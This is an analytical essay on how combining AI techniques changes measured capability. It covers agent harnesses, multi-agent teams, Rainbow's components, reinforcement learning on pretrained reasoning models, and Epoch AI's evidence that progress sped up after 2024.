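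Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5 on some test. They suspected that techniques for the same task overlap, so that two gains of 5 would combine to less than 25, but they found too few experiments to check. Results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, hint at such an overlap. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters and raised its success rate from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent. Two of the six accounted for the whole rise, and the sixth lowered the score slightly.

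### The same models in different harnesses

Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses, without converting the results into training computation. They tested nine models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000.

The effect of a specialised harness depended heavily on the task. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real software problems, twelve model settings averaged 42 per cent in SWE-Agent and 15 per cent in the general harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of 45 papers, CORE-Agent beat the general harness by an average of only 4 or 5 points. Within each specialised harness, scores ranged from 0 per cent for the weakest model to 54 per cent for the strongest in SWE-Agent, and from 7 to 51 per cent in CORE-Agent.

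SWE-Agent's average lead of 27 points over the general harness probably overstates the value of specialised tools, because OpenAI's models did strangely badly in the general harness. The o3 model solved no problems there, at a cost of $586, but solved 46 per cent of them in SWE-Agent. That looks more like an incompatibility between the model and the harness than a missing tool. For Anthropic's Claude models, SWE-Agent's average lead was about 18 points.

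Which of two models performs better can depend on the harness. On 300 web-browsing tasks on live websites, GPT-5 scored 42.3 per cent in a harness called SeeAct and 32.0 in one called Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.3 in SeeAct and 38.3 in Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models suit Browser-Use and OpenAI's models suit SeeAct, although OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did better in Browser-Use.

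SciCode provides the closest thing to a comparison of a hybrid with a model alone, because its 65 problems require programs that implement scientific methods, which a model can attempt to write without tools. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine model settings with and without tools. Tools raised the score for three, lowered it for four and made no difference to two. The average score was 3.8 per cent without tools and 3.2 per cent with them. At its low reasoning setting, o4-mini solved 9.2 per cent of the problems for $1.74 without tools and 4.6 per cent for $46.30 with them. One problem is worth 1.5 points, so most of these differences could be luck, but if such an expensive addition helped, the benefit ought to be visible somewhere in nine comparisons.

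Specialised agents didn't always score higher either. On GAIA, a test of general research questions, the general harness outscored a purpose-built research agent in six of the nine model settings tested with both.

All these scores are rough, because Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run of most combinations. They read the agents' logs on three of the benchmarks and found that in about 40 per cent of failed tasks the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Some harnesses therefore appear better only because they break less often.

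### Teams of agents

A harness can also run several copies of a model and let them divide the work. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate.
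- A mixed team has a coordinator and also lets some agents message each other directly.

The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, task instructions and total limit on steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score. An increase of 81 per cent on 34.9, for example, gives 63.1.

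| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching for linked facts | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | – | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
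| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (mixed) | −70% (independent) |

Teams helped a great deal on finance tasks because the work is easy to divide. A single agent had to read news and company filings one after another and ran out of steps before it had covered enough sources, while a team could search several at once.

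In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent can make a diorite wall in three steps. It looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so two of the three agents had nothing useful to do.

The independent team did worst on four of the six benchmarks, but this is weak evidence against ordinary ensembles because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out voting, so the final step put the answers together without comparing them. Results on the two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, are less certain than the others because each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

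### Why coordination uses up the budget

If the limit is 40 steps in total, a single agent can use all 40 on the task. Four agents get 10 each, and if each uses 4 to read and write messages, it has 6 left for work. That is enough if the task consists of four separate six-step searches. If the task consists of twelve steps that each depend on the one before, no member of the team can finish it, but the single agent can finish it in 12 of its 40 steps.

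Teams also lose information when agents pass messages. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one history, but team members have to summarise what they know for each other, and the sender may leave out a detail that seems unimportant but that the receiver needs.

Kim and colleagues put the overhead of coordination, relative to a single agent's work, at 58 per cent for independent teams, 263 per cent for decentralised teams, 285 per cent for centralised teams and 515 per cent for mixed teams. This overhead helps explain the losses, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the gains. They gave every arrangement the same limit on steps, but teams could still use different amounts of computation, so the centralised team's success in finance may be partly due to extra computation.

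The study reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by only 4.4, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by the share of tasks that ended in failure, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Adding more agents eventually makes each one less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in application development, the tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again as coordination came to dominate. Eight agents form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120, so a team in which every agent talks to every other soon spends most of its effort on communication. However, the paper measures token use, and the team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not produce the best software.

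Kim and colleagues also cite a report from Anthropic that agents consumed 15 times more tokens. A team that uses that many tokens should be compared with a single agent that is allowed the same number. When Tran and Kiela gave both the same number of thinking tokens on questions that required several facts, the single agent did about as well as the best team. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the task, because those questions must be worked through in order, while parts of financial research can be done in parallel.

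### Does the benefit shrink as the model improves?

The benefit of using a team of agents on fairly easy problems has shrunk a lot. Earlier papers had reported gains for teams built on ChatGPT. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated their experiments with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

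| Test | Model | Single agent | Team | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | ChatGPT | 67.0% | 87.7% | 20.7 | 63% |
| HumanEval | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.2% | 93.2% | 3.0 | 31% |
| MBPP | ChatGPT | 52.2% | 68.2% | 16.0 | 33% |
| MBPP | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 80.8% | 1.2 | 6% |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 77% | 85% | 8 | 35% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% | 94.6% | 0.8 | 13% |

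(The points gained are the differences between the scores. The paper prints 10.7 for HumanEval and 9 for GSM8K with ChatGPT, which its own scores don't support.)

The share of errors removed also fell by half or more on all three tests, so the gain in points was smaller not only because the newer model had fewer errors left to fix. By contrast, Symbolica's harness for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which let models test their code, kept removing about 30 per cent of the errors as the models improved. A debate between copies of one model mostly adds more opinions from that same model, which help less when the model is better.

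Some of the decline could come from comparing inventors' results with an outsider's. The ChatGPT figures come from the inventors of the multi-agent teams, who had a strong incentive to tune their systems, while Gao and colleagues ran the newer tests themselves.

A second experiment of theirs avoids this problem and gives a less clear answer. They sorted the problems by whether the team, the single agent, both or neither got them right. About 80 per cent fell into "both" or "neither". When they replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash, more problems fell into "both", but the numbers that only the team or only the single agent solved stayed about the same. The team's net advantage is the difference between those two numbers:

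team's score − single agent's score = solved only by the team − solved only by the single agent

If neither number changed much, the advantage didn't either. The team had close to a level effect over that one step between models, so the decline since ChatGPT may have come mostly from larger jumps in ability.

Some of the problems that only the single agent solved show how a team can spoil a good answer. In one programming task, other agents kept suggesting unusual cases to handle until the agent writing the code failed at the main task. In a mathematics debate, one agent reached the right answer, 55. The summary passed to the next round included only the fact that the three agents disagreed, and the same agent then changed its answer to 28.

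On AIME, the hardest mathematics test Gao and colleagues used, teams still beat single agents consistently, but the teams wrote 11 times as much text and read 220 times as much. Gao and colleagues did not give the single agent a matching text budget, so some of that lead could come from repeated attempts. Still, the exception makes sense if teams help most with problems that are hard for their underlying model.

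In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Their benchmark results only partly fit this threshold. Decentralised teams gained slightly on Workbench, where the single agent already scored 62.9 per cent, and teams did worst on PlanCraft, which combines a high single-agent score with strictly sequential work. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effects of those two factors. The statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out combinations. Kim and colleagues also report that the preferred arrangements stayed consistent on newer language models not used to build the statistical model, which suggests that a team suited to its task can still be useful after a better model arrives.

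Kapoor and colleagues' scores provide mixed evidence on harnesses. The table compares an earlier and a later model from each of two companies, in both the general and the specialised harness.

| Model | Software: general | Software: specialised | Gap | Papers: general | Papers: specialised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 26% | 50% | 24 | 31.1% | 35.6% | 4.5 |
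| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 42% | 54% | 12 | 35.6% | 51.1% | 15.5 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0% | 46% | 46 | 22.2% | 24.4% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 12% | 46% | 34 | 11.1% | 26.7% | 15.6 |

With both companies' newer models, SWE-Agent, the harness specialised for software problems, lost 12 points of its lead, while CORE-Agent, the harness specialised for reproducing papers, gained 11 to 13. For the Claude models, the change in the specialised harness's lead is 54 − 50 − 42 + 26 = −12 points on software and 51.1 − 35.6 − 35.6 + 31.1 = +11 points on papers. The better Claude model could do part of what SWE-Agent had added, and it used CORE-Agent much more effectively than the older model did.

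I would not put much weight on either figure alone, since 12 points is six software problems and 11 points is five papers. GPT-5's wider gap on papers also came mostly from a poor result in the general harness. But the scores do show that a better model does not always depend less on its harness.

Davidson and colleagues had noticed in 2023 that larger models often gained more from added techniques. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all, and asking a model to reason step by step helped large models most. (With data from more recent models, they found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning.) A simple formula can reconcile this with the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Suppose a model solves a share c of tasks alone, and a technique rescues each failed task with probability c, because a better model also uses the technique better. Then:

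gain = c(1 − c)

A model that solves 20 per cent of tasks alone gains 16 percentage points, one that solves 50 per cent gains 25, and one that solves 90 per cent gains 9. The benefit grows as the model gets better at using the technique and shrinks once few failures remain. Real harnesses follow this pattern less neatly. For example, SWE-Agent's lead shrank even though the newer models still solved fewer than half of the software problems in the general harness.

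The same scores give a rough estimate of how far ahead in time the older agents were. On reproducing papers, the general harness with Opus 4.1 scored 35.6 per cent, the same as CORE-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released six months earlier. On software, SWE-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet still beat the general harness with Opus 4.1, by 50 per cent to 42.

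## Several training methods in one model

A harness combines techniques while a model is running. Developers can also combine them during training, which produces a single network whose score looks like the result of one method. Reasoning models, which hold many of the recent records in mathematics and on the ARC puzzles, are trained this way. The effects of combining techniques are clearer in Rainbow, an older game-playing program, because its builders tested the parts separately.

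### Rainbow's six improvements

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It estimates the total future reward of each action it could take, and after each move it adjusts that estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ · (highest estimated value of any next action)

The discount γ is 0.99, which gives later rewards slightly less weight. By 2017 researchers had published many improvements to DQN, and Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, joined six of them:

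- Double Q-learning reduces overestimates. If three actions are each worth 10 and DQN's estimates are 9, 10 and 12, the 12 goes into the target. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one copy of the network and takes its value from another.
- Prioritised replay changes which past moves the program studies again. DQN picks them at random, while this method favours the ones it predicted worst.
- A dueling network estimates separately how good the situation is and how much better or worse than average each action is.
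- Multi-step learning counts the actual rewards of several moves, three in Rainbow, before it relies on an estimate.
- Distributional learning predicts how likely each possible total reward is, instead of only the average.
- Noisy networks add random variation to the network's calculations so that it tries new actions. The network can learn to ignore the variation.

The table gives each program's median score over 57 games, where 0 per cent is the score from random play and 100 per cent is a human expert's score. In the second column, games start from positions an expert reached, which tests whether a program has only learned to repeat its own games.

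| Program | Usual start | Start from human play |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double Q-learning | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy networks | 118% | 102% |
| Double Q-learning and prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double Q-learning and a dueling network | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional learning | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow's median human-normalised score was 59 percentage points above the best earlier program's when games began from the usual start, and 25 points above when they began from positions taken from human play. The comparison used nearly equal compute, since a full training run took about 10 days on one graphics processor and that time varied by less than 20 per cent between versions.

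The components' gains still overlapped. Double Q-learning added 38 points to DQN's median score, noisy networks 39 and distributional learning 85. Prioritised replay and the dueling network, each added separately to double Q-learning, contributed a further 23 and 34. These gains sum to 219 points without counting multi-step learning, but all six components together added only 144. The shortfall is large, even though medians from different experiments don't add up exactly.

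In the ablations, removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning hurt performance most, and the full Rainbow beat both reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning was the next most important, although removing it made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames. Noisy networks helped overall but lowered the score in some games. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning barely changed the median score.

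Double Q-learning had added 38 points to DQN but had only a small effect in Rainbow. Hessel and colleagues suspect that distributional learning had already solved the same problem. Rainbow's version of distributional learning can represent only reward totals between −10 and +10. Actual totals were often higher, so the program tended to underestimate rewards, and double Q-learning had few overestimates to correct. The ranking of the parts may not hold elsewhere, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that later work on smaller tests found different interactions.

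Rainbow also learned much faster than DQN, matching its final score after 7 million frames instead of the 200 million in a full run. At 60 frames a second, that is about 32 hours of play instead of 39 days. But how fast one program learns is only weak evidence of how fast the field improves. Separate improvements raised the best score from 79 to 164 per cent in about two years, and combining them added another 59 points at once. The combination raised the level of performance a lot, but the experiment could not show whether later gains came faster.

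### Why reasoning models need two kinds of training

Reasoning models combine pretraining, the text-prediction stage, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. (AlphaProof learned in a similar way, with a proof checker giving the reward.)

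Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If a model gets a problem right with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to find a correct answer. A model that succeeds once in a million tries will almost never earn a reward, and one that succeeds once in twenty will earn rewards 50,000 times as often.

A common training method called GRPO makes this limit concrete. It takes a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the others in the group. If all the answers are wrong, no answer is better than another and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct answer is:

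1 − (1 − p)⁸

This is 34 per cent when p is one in twenty, but 0.0008 per cent, or one group in 125,000, when p is one in a million.

Pretraining raises p by teaching the network language, facts and common ways of solving problems. But it trains the network to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so it doesn't directly favour correct answers, as reinforcement learning does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised a pretrained model's success rate on its training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent. A network without pretraining would score almost zero with or without reinforcement learning, so almost all of this gain comes from the interaction between the two methods: 42.5 − 26.1 − 0 + 0 = 16.4 points.

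In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how much pretraining on a setting a network needs before reinforcement learning can carry its skills over to that setting. They used small networks of 100 million parameters and artificial arithmetic stories, in which the same calculation might appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained the networks mostly on one setting, with varying amounts of very simple problems from a second, then applied reinforcement learning to both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining text, reinforcement learning failed to carry the network's skills over to it. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems ten times as long as the simple ones.

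The experiment also included a stage between the two, in which the network predicts text about problems it can only sometimes solve. With the same total computation, adding this stage produced results 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Real models learn from far messier text, so the 1 per cent threshold may not apply to them. But the experiment controls what the network has seen, which nobody can do with a commercial model.

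### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, its gains must stop once the model is fully reliable at them. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can also teach a model new abilities.

Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k with a large k shows roughly which problems are within reach at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems:

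| | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Real models followed this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it, given 128 attempts. On the AIME contest, the original model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

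A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems in a set of school arithmetic questions. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was properly reasoned. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a random program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

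*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) pursues the objection anyway, using a stricter measure that counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. It concludes that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning. This is compatible with much of Yue and colleagues' result, since a model can reason correctly more often without solving any new kind of problem.

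Experiments on combining skills address the disputed question more directly, but their results conflict. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). Models trained by reinforcement learning then solved games with more numbers and built expressions with structures they had not practised. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, training models on two separate skills (finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials) did not help them solve problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

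Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificial problems help reconcile these results. They pretrained a network on problems of 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they used reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the network could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on longer ones, by up to 42 per cent. Training on problems that were much too hard gave little benefit, as we would expect if the network almost never earned a reward. Yue and colleagues had mostly used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers heavily.

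The length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early in training, a model mostly reinforces the solutions it already finds often and rarely tries better but unlikely ones. If so, short experiments would show a model's abilities shrinking even if longer training could expand them.

Developers can also supply the missing solutions. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning extended the range of problems it could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families. Because the teacher adds knowledge, this doesn't show that reinforcement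 learning alone would have found the solutions.

The dispute matters less for practical capability than it might seem, because a model that becomes more reliable on familiar steps can complete long tasks that it usually failed before. If a task has 20 steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 12 per cent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 82 per cent.

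### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides the strongest evidence in any of the cases that combining techniques speeds up capability gains. It reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

Single benchmarks can't show a trend this long, because models typically reach the top of one within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The index joins many of them by estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is. A related index that Epoch built for mathematics uses this formula:

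probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. The method can put models released at different times on one scale because they share some tests, even if they were never all run on the same full set. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

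Epoch AI scored 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a date t₀:

score = A + Bt + C · max(0, t − t₀)

The slope is B before t₀ and B + C afterwards. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for t₀, and the best fit was 8 April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Because there were only 17 data points, Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. In the middle 90 per cent of the resamples, the later slope was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, so some acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain.

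Epoch links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. The dates match only roughly, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. By then, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, had raised the record from 127.3 to 132.3. However, the trend was fitted with two lines that must meet, which can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September could make the estimated break too early.

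Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) removes that restriction. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tests how well each curve predicts later models. For three of the four measures, including ECI, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump (a level effect) and then improved two to three times as fast (a rate effect).

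OpenAI's models in Epoch's earlier data allow a rough check. Its ordinary models gained 11.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 5.8 a year. Its reasoning models gained 16.8 points from o1-preview to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, or 13.5 a year. That is 2.3 times as fast, though the ratio depends on which models mark the start and end.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

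A faster trend among reasoning models doesn't prove that combining training methods caused the speedup. Epoch AI notes that developers also began letting models use much more computation per answer at about the same time. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, but at a much higher cost per answer. With training budgets growing about 4.1-fold a year, that is a large one-time gain, equal to 1.6 years of growth.

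DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models come closest to an ablation, because R1 adds reinforcement learning to the pretraining behind V3. The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In Epoch AI's data, the horizon was 18.5 minutes for V3 and 26.9 minutes for R1, a gain of 46 per cent for about 18 per cent more training computation. At the old rate of progress, when horizons doubled every seven months, a gain of that size would take just under four months. The margins of error overlap widely, and R1 also writes longer answers.

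*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, suggests that later reasoning models could have kept improving faster because reinforcement learning started from a very small share of computing budgets and so had room to grow unusually fast. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising the 1 to 10 increases the total by only 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, from 110 to 200, and another would take it to 1,100. On this account, combining the two methods speeds up gains only temporarily, because further growth in reinforcement learning soon requires a much larger total budget.

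The easy increases in reinforcement learning computation may have ended quickly. Notes in Epoch AI's data put this computation at about 10 per cent of that used for pretraining in OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They also mention a slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4, three months later, that implied 100 per cent. According to the forum post, progress was therefore likely to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

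Higher total spending could also have contributed, but steady growth in budgets would produce steady progress. Spending would explain an acceleration only if budgets had started growing faster around 2024. The 4.1-fold estimate dates from 2024, so it is too old to show whether they did.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Three of Epoch's four measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the result is also consistent with progress having sped up mainly on the kinds of tasks that developers trained for.

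The forum essay *General capability* objects to the index's scale, comparing it to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. If a point near the top of the index represents less real improvement than a point lower down, the line could bend upwards without any acceleration. METR's measure uses hours instead, and Epoch's first analysis found a similar but smaller change on it, 40 per cent from October 2024. The index's scale is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, although METR's tasks are also mostly technical.

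Data from 2026 suggest that fast progress continued but don't show why. In Epoch's April report, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted new models about as well as the two straight lines, so the growth rate remains uncertain. Globaia, a website that tracks such measurements, puts the horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026, up from about five hours for the best model of November 2025. The predicted slowdown had evidently not arrived by then, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Globaia also reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 found that progress there had about doubled. METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. The assessment concerned the acceleration of AI research, so if the estimate is right, help from AI systems could also have contributed to fast progress in 2026.

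### Small innovations and large ones

Pretraining also combines many techniques, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which of them made it more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and others had earlier estimated that by 2023, developers needed about 22,000 times less computation than in 2012 to train a language model of the same quality. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360.

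| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller innovations together | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, each share is the logarithm of one gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. For the Transformer, this is log 352 / log 3,360 = 0.72. The second row refers to a 2022 correction to an earlier rule, under which developers had put too much of a growing budget into larger networks and too little into more text.

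The smaller innovations include new activation functions, ways of encoding word order, and methods of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Most of those that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency less than twofold, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of every change tested, including the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM at a small scale, but the changes together produced a 7.9-fold improvement. A long list of published improvements can therefore suggest much more progress than a model makes by combining them.

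The two large changes helped more as computing budgets grew, so a developer with a fixed small budget did not get that added benefit. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at about 10¹⁶ operations, far below the scale of commercial models, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware.

The total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from small networks to budgets about a million times larger, and over that range a small error in the measured trend becomes a very large one. There is also a 6.5-fold gap between this total and the earlier estimate, which better training text might partly explain. The unequal division between large and small changes is much less sensitive to such errors than the total, since the Transformer's gain would still be the largest contribution even if it were ten times smaller.

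The same dependence on scale makes valuable combinations hard to recognise early. Laboratories usually test new techniques on small models first. At that size, a technique whose advantage grows with computation may look no better than a minor adjustment, or even worse than the method it would replace. Gundlach and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but they suggest that it might also depend on scale. If it does, part of the faster progress since 2024 relies on growing computing budgets and would fade if those budgets stopped growing.
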